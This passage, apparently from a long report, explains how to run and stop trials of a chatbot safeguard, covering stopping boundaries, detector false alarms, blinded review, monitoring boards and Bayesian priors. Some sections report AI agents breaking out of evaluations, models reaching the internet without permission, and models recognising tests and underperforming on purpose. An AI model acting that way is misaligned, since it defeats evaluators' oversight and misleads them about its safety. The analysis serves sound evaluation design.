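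Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney criticized how stopped trials were matched with completed ones. One stopped trial of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, had a hazard ratio (a comparison of event rates over time) of 0.48, while the three completed trials matched with it had a pooled risk ratio of 0.80. But two of those three trials treated cancer that had already spread, which is a different use of the drug. The only comparable trial had a hazard ratio of 0.42.

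Bassler and two colleagues replied that results from the stopped trials still looked better when compared with those from all trials, including the stopped ones, with a ratio of 0.85. They accepted that neither comparison was perfect and that the best figure might lie between 0.71 and 0.85.

In the simplified safeguard trial, the average rate ratio is about 0.17 among trials that stop early and 0.51 among those that continue. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.33, while dividing it by the true ratio of 0.5 gives 0.34. This suggests that the selective comparison with continuing trials hardly changes the answer when only one trial in ten stops. Goodman and his co-authors are right that reviewers should include stopped trials when they pool results. But a company whose only trial stopped at 18 events can't rely on an average over trials it never ran.

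Simulation avoids the matching problem because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials modelled on a typical stopped trial from Montori's review. They based the true effects on the guesses of eight physicians and pharmacists, who thought that half of new drugs for common conditions do nothing and 1% cut risk by 60%. Each trial had one interim look with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Among the 4.7% of trials that stopped early, the median observed risk reduction was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%.

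These results partly support both sides. Simulated trials that ran to their planned end and reached significance also exaggerated the benefit, typically by 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for those that stopped early. Selecting any trial for its impressive result has this effect, as Goodman and his co-authors had argued. But the number of events mattered most. Making the boundary stricter, by raising the threshold for z from 2 to 3, reduced the typical exaggeration only from 15.7 to 14.5 points. To keep it below 5 points, a trial needed about 250 events, which in the safeguard trial would take 3.3 million users. Liu and Garrison's figures depend on what the panel expected of heart drugs, and with more pessimistic guesses the exaggeration rose to 24 points.

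### Correcting the estimate

Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming accepted that early stopping exaggerates benefits, but saw this as a reason to adjust the estimate rather than continue the trial. But only 14 of the 143 trials in Montori's review reported any adjustment for stopping early, and only five of those adjusted the estimated effect itself.

One kind of correction removes an estimate's average error over all the trials a design could produce. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) quotes statisticians who point out that an estimate can be right on average by being too high in trials that stop early and too low in those that stop late. Such a correction does little for a trial that has stopped at its first look.

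Another kind of correction considers only trials that stop at the same look. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021) reviews several versions. In the safeguard trial, a split at 18 events crosses Pocock's boundary only if one group has three events or fewer. The company can look for the true rate ratio at which trials that stop there would average as many safeguard-group events as it observed. This lowers the estimated reduction from 88% to 81% for a 16–2 split, and from 80% to 27% for a 15–3 split. A single event makes this much difference because 15–3 is the weakest result that could have stopped the trial for benefit. With so few events, the correction is a useful warning but too unstable to be the main estimate.

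Goodman and his co-authors prefer shrinkage, which pulls a surprising estimate toward what similar treatments have achieved. Suppose, as in the earlier Bayesian example, that one safeguard in ten halves the harm and the rest do nothing. A 15–3 split is 22 times as probable if the safeguard works as if it does nothing, so the probability that it works rises from 10% to 71%, and the expected reduction in harm is 36%. If the starting probability were 50%, the expected reduction would be 48%. Both figures assume that no safeguard does better than halving the harm, so the company should choose its assumptions before it sees the split.

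Bassler and colleagues would instead require a large number of events before a trial can stop for benefit. If the safeguard works as hoped, continuing its trial from 18 events to 90 would mean another 48 severe harms among users without it, 24 of which it would have prevented. That is a lot of harm to accept for a better estimate. If the safeguard is cheap and has few side effects, the company should stop and publish the shrunken estimate. Waiting makes more sense if a 30% reduction in harm would not justify the safeguard's expense and side effects but an 80% reduction would.

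### When false alarms outnumber harms

So far, every event has been a confirmed harm. A company with a million users will probably rely on software to find possible harms, and the software will misclassify some cases.

In October 2026 Anthropic described a detector that has its chatbot, Claude, assess the safety of each conversation right after replying. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the detector caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations on one model and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures were measured against a more expensive classifier, not confirmed harm, so they don't show how well the detector finds real injuries.

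Suppose the company used a detector with the same error rates in the safeguard trial and assessed each user once.

| Per 100,000 users | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | 10 | 5 |
| Harms the detector flags | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags | about 1,008 | about 1,004 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags would mark real harm, and halving the harm would reduce the number of flags by 0.4%. For 90% power, the company would need roughly 280 million users if it compared flags and 1.2 million if it compared confirmed harms. Assessing every conversation would make this worse, because a harmless user with 50 conversations would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the detector's errors were independent.

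The same error rates are tolerable when the problem is common. *Improving the outcomes of primary care attenders with common mental disorders* (Patel, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial in Goa, India, that screened patients for depression and anxiety with a questionnaire. The researchers expected about 30% of the positive results to be wrong, and used a structured interview to identify the definite cases. Most positive results were real because up to 30% of primary care patients have such disorders, whereas the severe harm in the safeguard trial is 3,000 times rarer.

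A detector with no false positives in testing may still produce too many in use. Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In tests, it caught 94.8% of harmful queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Zero false alarms among 300 harmless prompts would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of 1%, by the rule of three. The company would need about 38,000 harmless conversations with no false alarm to show that false alarms would not outnumber real flags in the group without the safeguard.

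A detector can also be designed to catch the wrong thing. Lü Qian (2026), in Yicai's *31-year-old engineer dies after following ChatGPT's advice to reduce medication*, notes that Anthropic built its detector mainly to catch users who misuse the model, for example to plan cyberattacks. The article mainly covers a lawsuit over the death of a woman with epilepsy, whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut her medication. OpenAI said the model involved was an older version. If the allegation is true, she was not misusing the model, and the injury happened outside the conversation.

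### Blinded review

The usual remedy is to have trained reviewers check each flag without knowing which group the user is in. Two reviewers separately apply a written definition of severe harm, and a third settles disagreements. Only the cases they confirm count toward the boundary. Hiding the group is harder in a chatbot trial than in a drug trial, because the safeguard changes what the chatbot writes. The company can remove the chatbot's replies from the transcript, or give reviewers only the evidence about what happened to the user. In Montori's review, only 41% of the medical trials reported blinding the people who judged outcomes.

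In a trial with 1.2 million users, reviewers would have to check about 12,000 flags to find 70 real harms. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every flag, the review would take about 8,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. The detector would also miss about 20 of the expected 90 harms, so the company would need to enrol around 1.5 million users to reach 90 confirmed events.

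The reviewers must also be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000, the trial gains about 12 false events, six in each group, and a real reduction of 50% looks like 44%. If they wrongly confirm one in 100, it looks like 22%. Errors that are equally common in both groups move the rate ratio toward 1. They rarely create a false benefit, but they make a futility rule more likely to end the trial of a safeguard that works, and they make a trial of a harmful safeguard less likely to cross the boundary for harm.

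Detection errors are worse when their rates differ between groups. Suppose the safeguard makes distressed users less explicit, so the detector catches 60% of harms in the safeguard group and 78% in the other group. A useless safeguard would then appear to prevent 23% of harms. Every stopping rule fails here, including anytime-valid ones, because they all assume that a useless safeguard divides the recorded events equally. Adding users would make the false result look more certain without correcting it.

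Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations would hardly help, because reviewers would have to read about 45,000 of them to find one missed harm in the group without the safeguard. Sources that don't depend on the detector, such as complaints or follow-up calls to users in both groups, would be a better check. The company should also base its pause rule on unconfirmed reports, so that a slow review doesn't delay the response to an obvious danger.

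### One incident or seven hundred events

In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents took part in one break-in. The number of agents is relevant to how much damage the attack could do. But an evaluator estimating how often such evaluations end in a break-in should count one event, because the agents were in contact with one another and could have failed together. Counting 700 independent failures would greatly overstate the evidence.

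Anthropic's own breaches have a similar structure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the company's search for cases where models had reached the open internet without permission. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they had no access. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, but that rate is of little use for predicting breaches in the next partner's evaluations. The relevant rate is one faulty setup out of however many Anthropic has used.

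When harms cluster, the effect on a stopping rule depends on how the company assigns the safeguard. Patel and colleagues randomised 24 clinics instead of individual patients. Suppose the company randomises whole organisations, and harms occur in clusters of three because a dangerous idea spreads among colleagues. A 15–3 split then consists of six clusters, five in one group and one in the other. A safeguard with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven 0.75% of the time with 18 independent events, but 22% of the time with six clusters.

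More events of the same kind don't solve the problem. If events come in groups of m and each group falls entirely on one side, the standard error grows by a factor of √m. For a 60–30 split, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio is 0.32 to 0.77 if the events are independent, but 0.23 to 1.07 if they come in threes. A spending function also fails, because it treats the 90 events as independent when there are only 30 independent groups.

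Randomising individual users gives better protection. If a jailbreak spreads through a forum and reaches users in both groups, the resulting harms will still split between the groups like coin tosses when the safeguard is useless, so the false-positive rate doesn't change. Repeated harms to the same user always fall in one group, so the company should count only the first harm to each user.

If agents can communicate, randomising them individually would not work, because an agent without the safeguard could pass instructions to an agent with it. The evaluator should assign the safeguard to whole runs and count at most one event per run. The protocol should also define in advance when several harms count as one incident, and reviewers who don't know which group a run belongs to should apply the definition. Otherwise the company could merge harms in the safeguard group into fewer incidents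 after seeing the results. A pause rule doesn't need this correction, because a burst of harms with a single cause is a good reason to pause.

### A trial that changes partway

Suppose the safeguard trial has a 25–11 split after 36 events, one event short of Pocock's boundary. The company then installs an improved safeguard, and the next 18 events split 11–7. The total is now 36–18, which crosses the boundary at the third look. The company would release the new version mainly on evidence about the old one. The new version's 11–7 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.48.

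Every stopping rule that adds up results across versions has this weakness. The simplest solution is to freeze the safeguard until the trial ends. If the company must change it, for instance to fix a dangerous fault, it should restart the count, as in Wald's test. A combined test can still show that at least one version reduced harm, but not which one.

An update to the underlying chatbot is less damaging if both groups get it at the same time, because the comparison remains fair. The safeguard may still work better with the old or new version, so the company should report results separately for each.

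The users can also change. In a randomised trial, a sudden influx of vulnerable people affects both groups alike, but a rollout may have no comparison group. When the known rate of harm is 10 in 100,000, the vaccine-style test described earlier triggers an alarm at a seventh harm among the first 20,000 users. The chance of seven or more harms among those users is 0.5% if the new version is harmless and its users resemble the earlier ones. If the new users are at twice the risk, the chance is 11%, even though the new version is still harmless. Keeping a randomly chosen share of users on the old version throughout the rollout provides the missing comparison group.

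Randomisation doesn't help if users leave one group more often than the other. People in distress who dislike the safeguard might switch to another chatbot, and the company would never hear about their injuries. The company should count harms among everyone it assigned to the safeguard, including those who quit, which means contacting people after they leave.

### Late reports

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, according to The Next Web. Any count made in between would have missed it.

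Delays in confirming harms mostly just slow a trial down if they are the same in both groups, provided that the company measures progress in confirmed events. Unequal delays can produce a false benefit. Suppose the safeguard only sends users to outside helplines, which prevents no injuries but means the company learns of them later. At the first look, the company has confirmed 90% of the harms so far in the group without the safeguard and 60% in the other. Each confirmed event then has a 60% chance of coming from the group without the safeguard, and the chance that at least 15 of 18 confirmed events come from that group rises from 0.4% to 3.3%. The risk is greatest with rules that allow an early stop for benefit, such as Pocock's boundary and continuous betting, because recent users make up most of the data at the start.

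The company can correct this by counting only users who enrolled early enough for nearly all reports to have arrived, for example at least 60 days before the look. Partial follow-up weights, as in TITE-Safety, use more of the data but must match the actual delays in each group. After a stop, the company should keep collecting reports on everyone already enrolled and publish the updated split, even if it no longer crosses the boundary. The company shouldn't wait 60 days to check the boundary for harm, since a report that has already arrived may be enough to justify a pause.

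### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company adds that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either on instruction or by its own choice.

An unsafe model can pass a test that uses a stopping rule even if it recognises only some of the test prompts. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful responses is 1 in 1,000, the unacceptable rate in Wald's test, but it recognises nine in ten test prompts and always responds safely to those. Its measured rate is 1 in 10,000, far below the acceptable 1 in 2,000, so it will almost certainly pass. A group-sequential or Bayesian rule would fail in the same way, and all three would tend to stop early because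 the results look so good.

Tests that are more like ordinary use should help, but Anthropic acknowledges that its methods for measuring whether a model recognises a test are imperfect. The safeguard trial is less vulnerable to this recognition than a benchmark because its participants are real users with real problems. An evaluator who has only test prompts should compare the harm rate in the test with the rate in a reviewed sample of actual use, although for a harm of 1 in 10,000 the sample would need tens of thousands of conversations.

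## Monitoring boards and who may see interim results

Late reports, disputed cases and users who drop out can change what a 15–3 split means, and no boundary allows for all of them. In medical trials of serious outcomes, a monitoring board usually weighs these problems. Its members are outside experts who see the interim results and advise the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) on whether to continue. Some trials had boards by the early 1960s. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees, because people who design and run a trial can't be expected to judge its early results objectively.

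### From charter to recommendation

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for sponsors, describes how a board should work. In the safeguard trial, the company and the board would agree on a charter before the first user enrolled. The charter lists the questions the board must answer, the recommendations it can make, when it meets, who may see which data, and the stopping boundaries. The company might choose O'Brien–Fleming for benefit and the more lenient limit for harm, at the same five looks as before.

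The company sponsoring the trial normally appoints the board's members. The FDA recommends specialists in the relevant field and a statistician who knows the trial's methods, plus an ethicist if the risks are unusually high. Apart from their fees, members should have no financial ties to the company or its direct competitors. People known for strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. A board for the safeguard trial might include a psychiatrist, a statistician and an engineer who knows how language models fail.

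A separate committee decides which injuries count as events without knowing which group each user is in, like the blinded reviewers described earlier. The board doesn't do this because it knows the groups. An independent statistician who isn't on the board then matches the confirmed events to the groups and writes a report in two parts.

The open part of the interim report covers enrolment, dropouts, late data and other matters that don't reveal how the groups compare. Company staff can read it and discuss it with the board in an open session. The closed part gives the results for each group, which the board and the statistician compare in a closed session that no one else attends.

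Afterwards the board sends the company a recommendation to continue, change, suspend or stop the trial. Most often it advises the company to continue as planned, and the report can be a single sentence. If the board recommends a change, it should reveal only as much of the data as the company needs to make a reasonable decision.

The board should know which group has the safeguard. Some trials label the groups A and B, but the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recommends against relying on codes alone, because stopping for harm often requires different evidence than stopping for benefit. Suppose group A has had 25 injuries and group B 11. If B has the safeguard, the result is promising but short of the 28–8 split that O'Brien–Fleming requires, so the trial continues. If A has the safeguard, the same numbers reach the limit for harm.

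### Why the company should not see the split

A company that knows the interim results can bias the trial without meaning to. Suppose there have been 36 injuries, 20 in one group and 16 in the other, and ten of them are doubtful cases, three in the first group and seven in the second. Excluding the doubtful cases would leave 17 and 9, doubling the gap between the groups. There may be good reasons for a narrower definition of severe harm, but if the company has seen these numbers, nobody can tell whether they influenced its choice. A company that hasn't seen them can change the definition on its merits.

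Trials that last for months or years often need design changes. A competitor might publish results that make one of the outcomes obsolete, or enrolment might be too slow. The FDA warns that a sponsor who has seen the interim data may be unable to make even an essential change without introducing a bias that nobody can measure. The usual solution is to show the interim results to the board but not to the sponsor, and to leave any redesign to the sponsor.

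Interim results can leak. If users or staff heard that there had been 12 injuries without the safeguard and 6 with it, some might leave the group without it or report their injuries differently. The FDA notes that someone who knows the results could give them away by a facial expression. In a commercial trial, keeping interim results from the sponsor can also protect it from problems under securities law.

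The statistician who knows the trial best usually works for the sponsor. If that person prepares the closed report and then attends meetings about the trial's design, the interim results may influence any opinion they give. The FDA therefore considers an outside statistician the safest choice for important trials, although an outsider may understand the trial less well and is still paid by the sponsor.

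These precautions are harder to apply when events are rare, because one person may handle enough of the cases to work out the result. In the safeguard trial, an employee who investigated all of the first 18 injuries could recognise the safeguard's replies in the transcripts and count the injuries in each group. The company would need to divide the cases among several people or have an outside team handle them.

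Even the total number of injuries across both groups gives some indication of whether the safeguard works. Suppose the company is confident that the rate without the safeguard is 10 in 100,000. Among the first 600,000 users, it should then expect 60 injuries if the safeguard does nothing and 45 if it halves the harm, and a total of 45 is about eight times as probable in the second case as in the first. Sponsors routinely see such totals, which is tolerable when the rate without the safeguard is uncertain. But a company that has measured this rate precisely in earlier users should consider keeping the total from the people who make decisions about the trial.

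Keeping interim results secret must not delay an urgent response. ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), requires sponsors to act promptly on immediate hazards to participants. The company can pause the trial over a dangerous transcript without waiting for the board to meet or knowing how the harmful outcomes are split between the groups. The FDA also accepts that a sponsor that expects severe side effects and must watch for them continuously may need to see comparative safety data.

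### What official guidance requires

The FDA's 2006 guidance is still the final version. The 2024 draft will replace it when finished, but the FDA listed the draft as not in effect in July 2026. Both documents contain only recommendations. FDA regulations require a board only for certain emergency research on patients who can't consent, such as people who arrive at hospital unconscious.

In 2006 the FDA recommended a board for any controlled trial, whatever its size, that compares rates of death or major illness, but not for most other studies. In its 2024 draft guidance, it "strongly recommends" one if participants are at risk of serious illness or death. ICH says only that sponsors "may consider" a board. By the FDA's standard, the safeguard trial should have one. The Korean trial of an AI coach has no board. Whether it should is less clear, because the trial is short and small but its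 researchers watch for suicide attempts.

A board is most useful when individual cases can't show what caused the harm. The FDA contrasts heart attacks in older patients, which happen with or without the drug, with conditions such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction in which a single case may point to the drug. A sponsor's own safety staff can recognise harms like the skin reaction, but only a comparison of the groups can reveal an increase in heart attacks. A suicide attempt by a chatbot user is usually as hard to attribute as a heart attack, unless the transcript shows what the chatbot contributed.

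The FDA acknowledges that monitoring boards are rarely if ever fully independent, since sponsors generally choose the members, set their task and pay them. Stricter rules on independence would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject. ICH asks for relevant expertise, "managed conflicts of interest", written procedures and a record of decisions, which leaves sponsors considerable freedom.

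The board's advice doesn't normally bind the sponsor, and the FDA states that the sponsor makes the final decision to stop. But a sponsor can't easily conceal advice about harm. It must investigate whether it has to report the finding to the FDA, and the ethics boards that approved the trial must be told about significant new information. The FDA can also ask for the board's records and the interim data after the trial ends.

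### Boundaries and judgement

A board usually recommends stopping when the results cross a boundary, but the FDA says that the board is "not obligated to do so", for example when a treatment has strong evidence of benefit but also new signs of side effects.

The safeguard trial could present a similar problem. Suppose the split is 28–8 at the second look, which just crosses the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, but users with the safeguard are leaving at twice the rate of the others and the company hasn't traced them. One unreported injury among the safeguard users who left would make the split 28–9 and lower z from 3.33 to 3.12, below the boundary of 3.23. The board could reasonably ask for follow-up calls before recommending a stop.

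Continuing an evaluation after it crosses the boundary for benefit doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because the design already counts every crossing as a positive finding. But while the evaluation continues, users in the control group go without a safeguard that probably works.

Stopping for benefit before the results reach a boundary is riskier, because the planned false-positive rate no longer holds. Under Pocock's boundary, the safeguard trial stops at 15–3 on the first look and has an overall false-positive rate of 4.2%. If the board would also stop at 14–4 in either direction, the rate rises to about 6%. Nobody can calculate the rate without knowing which near misses the board would accept.

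Boards usually require less proof to stop early for harm than for benefit. They also consider evidence that the stopping boundaries don't include, such as a run of similar transcripts or results from a related trial.

A board's job also includes questioning a threshold when the interim data cast doubt on the assumption behind it. The board of the two aducanumab trials recommended stopping for futility under a rule that assumed the drug had similar effects in both, even though the interim results pointed in opposite directions.

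### Oversight bodies for AI

A monitoring board sees results during the trial, is largely independent of the company and works from a written rule. It can't halt the trial on its own, but it leaves records that a regulator can inspect. AI companies have several kinds of oversight, and each has some of these features.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than a medical monitoring board. Heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* reports that the committee, reorganised in 2024, can stop the release of a model over safety concerns and receives regular reports on models in development. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. All four members also sat on OpenAI's board of directors, so heise online questioned how the committee could be independent. Under the FDA's criteria, a sponsor's directors could not serve on a monitoring board. The power to stop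 a release also differs from a rule for stopping a test, because it doesn't specify which interim results should lead to action.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes METR as a nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and publishes its findings. METR is a separate organisation, but it receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Its influence comes from publishing its findings and from its access to the models, which it depends on the companies to provide.

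The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models, but Hatheway points out that it does so under voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She thinks its evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

Two newer commitments could come closer to a monitoring board. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'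 AI development* (2026).

An evaluator working inside a company might see results while a test is running. An auditor who arrives after the test can check whether the company followed its stopping rule, but can't protect anyone during the test. The value of both commitments, and of the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, depends on when outsiders see the data, whether they have a written rule to check, and what happens if they object.

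Outside checks of this kind were rare until recently. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside evaluators mostly examine narrow technical claims about a model. They see little evidence that anyone provides assurance that companies comply with their own safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to their board or an equivalent body, but it lets each company choose the assessor.

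heise online also mentions a body with binding power. Meta's Oversight Board consists of people with no other position at the company, and Meta must follow its decisions. Those decisions concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, not safety tests, but they show that a technology company can give outsiders the final word on a limited set of questions.

### Should AI tests have monitoring boards?

The main argument for monitoring boards is that AI companies have the same conflict of interest as drug companies. The people who run the test want to release the product, and early results can tempt them to stop when the numbers suit them. Letting only the board see interim results for each group removes much of that temptation. A board also costs little compared with enrolling a million users.

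Drug companies run many of their own trials, choose and pay the monitoring boards, and make the final decision to stop. Hatheway therefore overstates the difference between AI and medicine when she argues that, in medicine, society doesn't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks. Medicine does differ in separating the people who know the interim results from those who manage the trial, and in having a regulator who can inspect the records. An AI company could adopt this separation voluntarily, but it can't create the regulator.

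The most practical objection to monitoring boards is that they may be too slow. An automated evaluation may finish in hours, before a board could meet. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. If the company enrolled 240,000 users a month, the safeguard trial would take five months, and a new model might appear before the fourth look.

The FDA faces the same problem with short medical trials and suggests planned pauses or a single independent monitor in place of a full board. Either could work for automated tests. The evaluator could write the stopping rule in advance, let software apply it and send the log to an outside monitor. A full board makes more sense for months-long trials on real users.

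Many AI tests also have no fixed end, because developers keep updating the system and monitoring it after release. In medicine, some sponsors use a single board to oversee a whole development programme, and the FDA sees advantages in sharing safety findings between closely related trials. A standing board could similarly follow a chatbot through successive versions, but it would still need a separate count and a defined end for each version.

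Secrecy is a stronger objection for some tests than for others. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors technical access improves their work but increases the risk of leaks, and they suggest tiered access, secure rooms and time limits. The board of the safeguard trial would need only the split, the dropout figures and redacted accounts of the injuries, not the model's code or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The first closed report could fit on a few pages. But if a test measures whether a model can help to make a weapon, the results themselves may be dangerous, and the company would have to restrict the board to people with security clearance.

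Requiring board members to be independent reduces an already small pool of candidates. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, according to Hatheway, and most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. The FDA's advice against members with ties to direct competitors would exclude many of the rest.

Independent board members are hardest to find when the test requires detailed knowledge of AI. Psychiatrists and biostatisticians could fill most seats on the safeguard trial's board, with only one or two members who understand chatbots. A board for a test of whether AI agents can escape a closed network would need several people who could recognise an escape in the logs, and many people with that skill work for the company running the test or for one of its rivals.

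## When the parties disagree about stopping

Even if an independent board reads the interim results fairly and the parties agree about the data, they can still disagree about stopping, because a wrong decision is worse for some of them than for others. A user without the safeguard wants it as soon as it probably works, while a regulator may want much stronger proof.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the safeguard trial has promising results at an interim look. Stopping for benefit is a mistake if the safeguard does nothing, but so is continuing if it works.

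Users without the safeguard lose most from a needless delay, since they face the full risk until the trial ends. Users who have it keep it whether or not the trial stops for benefit, so that decision matters little to them, but a stop for harm matters a great deal. Future users also lose from a delay, but they may lose more if a useless safeguard discourages the company from building a better one. If the safeguard is useless, the company pays to run it but gets good publicity until someone discovers the mistake. A regulator can expect blame for approving a useless safeguard, while the people harmed during a delay are hard to identify. An evaluator paid by the company has no direct stake in the safeguard but may want another contract.

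These losses determine how sure each party needs to be. Let p be the probability that the safeguard works, W the loss from wrongly adopting it, and D the loss from a needless delay. The expected loss is (1 − p)W from stopping and pD from continuing, so stopping is better when

p > W ÷ (W + D).

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. The ratios below are invented.

| Party | Loss from wrong adoption ÷ loss from needless delay | Stops for benefit when p is above |
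|---|---|---|
| Users without the safeguard | 1/9 | 10% |
| Company | 1 | 50% |
| Future users | 4 | 80% |
| Regulator | 19 | 95% |

An evaluator who cares mainly about a reputation for accuracy might have a ratio of 9 and stop at 90%. One who fears losing the contract might adopt the company's 50% threshold.

Suppose everyone starts out believing that the safeguard is equally likely to halve the harm or do nothing. A 12–6 split at the first look raises the probability that it works to 73%, so the company would stop while future users and the regulator would continue. A 26–10 split at the second look raises it to 97%, so everyone would stop. But if the regulator starts out believing that only one safeguard in ten works, 26–10 raises the probability only to 77%, and the regulator would continue. Disputes about stopping can therefore come from different losses, different starting beliefs or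 both.

The formula assumes that the finished trial always gives the right answer. It also implies that parties should demand more certainty at late looks, because a delay does less harm when the trial is nearly over. The O'Brien–Fleming rule instead requires less certainty at later looks. Starting from even odds, a result exactly on its boundary at the second look implies a 99% probability that the safeguard works, compared with 84% at the last look.

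### Convincing a sceptic and an enthusiast

*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) does not assign losses to the outcomes of a trial, because doctors are free to choose treatments and nobody can predict what will follow from publishing a "conclusive" result. A chatbot company decides for all its users, so the consequences are easier to predict, but the company and its regulator would still value them differently.

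Spiegelhalter and colleagues propose stopping a trial only when its results would convince the people who are hardest to persuade. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives a 5% chance that the treatment does at least as well as the planners hope. An enthusiastic prior has the same spread but is centred on the hoped-for effect, so it gives a 5% chance that the treatment has no benefit or does harm. They would check whether results suggesting an effect in either direction convince the sceptic, and whether results suggesting little or no effect convince the enthusiast.

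With 90% power and a two-sided 5% test, each prior carries as much weight as about a quarter of the planned events. In the safeguard trial, it is as if each person had already seen 22 or 23 events, split evenly for the sceptic and about 15 to 7 for the enthusiast.

Suppose the real split is 26–10 after 36 events. Pocock's boundary would stop the trial, but O'Brien–Fleming's requires 28–8, so the trial would continue. The sceptic adds the imaginary events to the real ones, which leaves the difference at 16 and raises the total to about 58.5. Dividing 16 by √58.5 gives 2.09, so the sceptic's probability that the safeguard reduces harm is 98%. The enthusiast starts with a lead of about eight events and ends at 99.9%.

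An exact calculation also gives 98% for the sceptic, but the standard error formula √(1/a + 1/b) gives 97%. If the rule required 97.5%, the choice of approximation would determine whether the trial stopped. The protocol should therefore specify the calculation as well as the prior.

With a 97.5% threshold, the sceptic would stop for benefit at splits of 16–2, 26–10, 36–18, 46–26 and 56–34 at the five successive looks. Each split is within one event of Pocock's boundary, so a firm sceptical prior has much the same effect here as a correction for repeated looks. The prior also lowers the estimated benefit. At 26–10, the observed reduction in harm is 62%, while the sceptic's middle estimate is 43%.

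The sceptic may also want to know whether the benefit is large enough to matter. Spiegelhalter and colleagues use a "range of equivalence", a range of effect sizes for which neither treatment is clearly preferable once cost and side effects are considered. If the safeguard must cut harm by at least 20% to be worth having, then at 26–10 the sceptic is only about 90% sure that it does.

After an even 18–18 split of events, the enthusiast would still give an 85% probability that the safeguard helps and a 57% probability that it cuts harm by a fifth or more. The futility rule described earlier would stop the evaluation at that point, so the two approaches can disagree sharply when events are few.

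It would be dangerous for a board to wait until the enthusiast is convinced of harm, because people would remain exposed to a probable harm in the meantime. At 36 events, the enthusiast would need a split of 6–30 to be 97.5% sure that the safeguard increases harm. The sceptic would need 10–26, and the lenient harm rule borrowed from the rotavirus trial stops at 11–25.

### Priors in real trials

Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an example in which results convinced people who had been hopeful. A British trial compared neutron therapy with conventional radiotherapy for pelvic cancers. Before seeing any results, ten clinicians and physicists said, on average, that they would recommend neutrons if one-year survival rose from 50% to 61.5%. Together they gave a 26% chance of a benefit that large and a 28% chance that neutrons were worse. After 59 deaths, patients on neutron therapy were dying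 faster. Even with the experts' fairly hopeful prior, the probability of a worthwhile benefit fell to 0.4%. The monitoring board endorsed the lead investigator's decision to stop enrolling patients.

The method can also keep a trial going. *Monitoring of large randomised clinical trials* (Parmar, Griffiths and colleagues) describes two trials of intensive radiotherapy, one for lung cancer and one for head and neck cancer. Every year the board asked whether the results would persuade a sceptic that the treatment was worthwhile, or an enthusiast that it was not. The answer was always no, and both trials enrolled patients for as long as planned. A conventional rule based on p-values would probably have stopped the lung cancer trial. Whether continuing was better depends on the losses, because control patients may have gone without a better treatment in the meantime.

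### Who chooses the priors

In the head and neck cancer trial, nine clinicians gave their expectations for the new treatment, and the ranges that two of them thought possible did not overlap. Spiegelhalter and colleagues averaged the nine distributions to represent a typical participating clinician. In *Prospective application of Bayesian monitoring and analysis*, Vail, Hornbuckle and colleagues (2001) rejected clinicians' priors for monitoring their trial because opinions varied so much.

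A company's engineers know the safeguard best, but they have reasons to be optimistic. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of methods for assessing medical treatments, warns that subjective priors tend to have predictable biases and that anyone who uses one must state the evidence behind it. It suggests using standard priors, such as the sceptical one, to find a reasonable range.

Even a standard sceptical prior is easy to manipulate, because it depends on the effect the planners hope for. Suppose the company claims that its safeguard will cut harm by 80%. A sceptic who gives that claim a 5% chance has a much wider prior than one who gives a 5% chance to a 50% cut. The wider prior has the weight of only about four events, so a 26–10 split would leave this sceptic more than 99% sure of a benefit. The company could therefore make the sceptic easier to convince by exaggerating the effect it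 hopes for. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give a similar warning about unrealistic planning assumptions.

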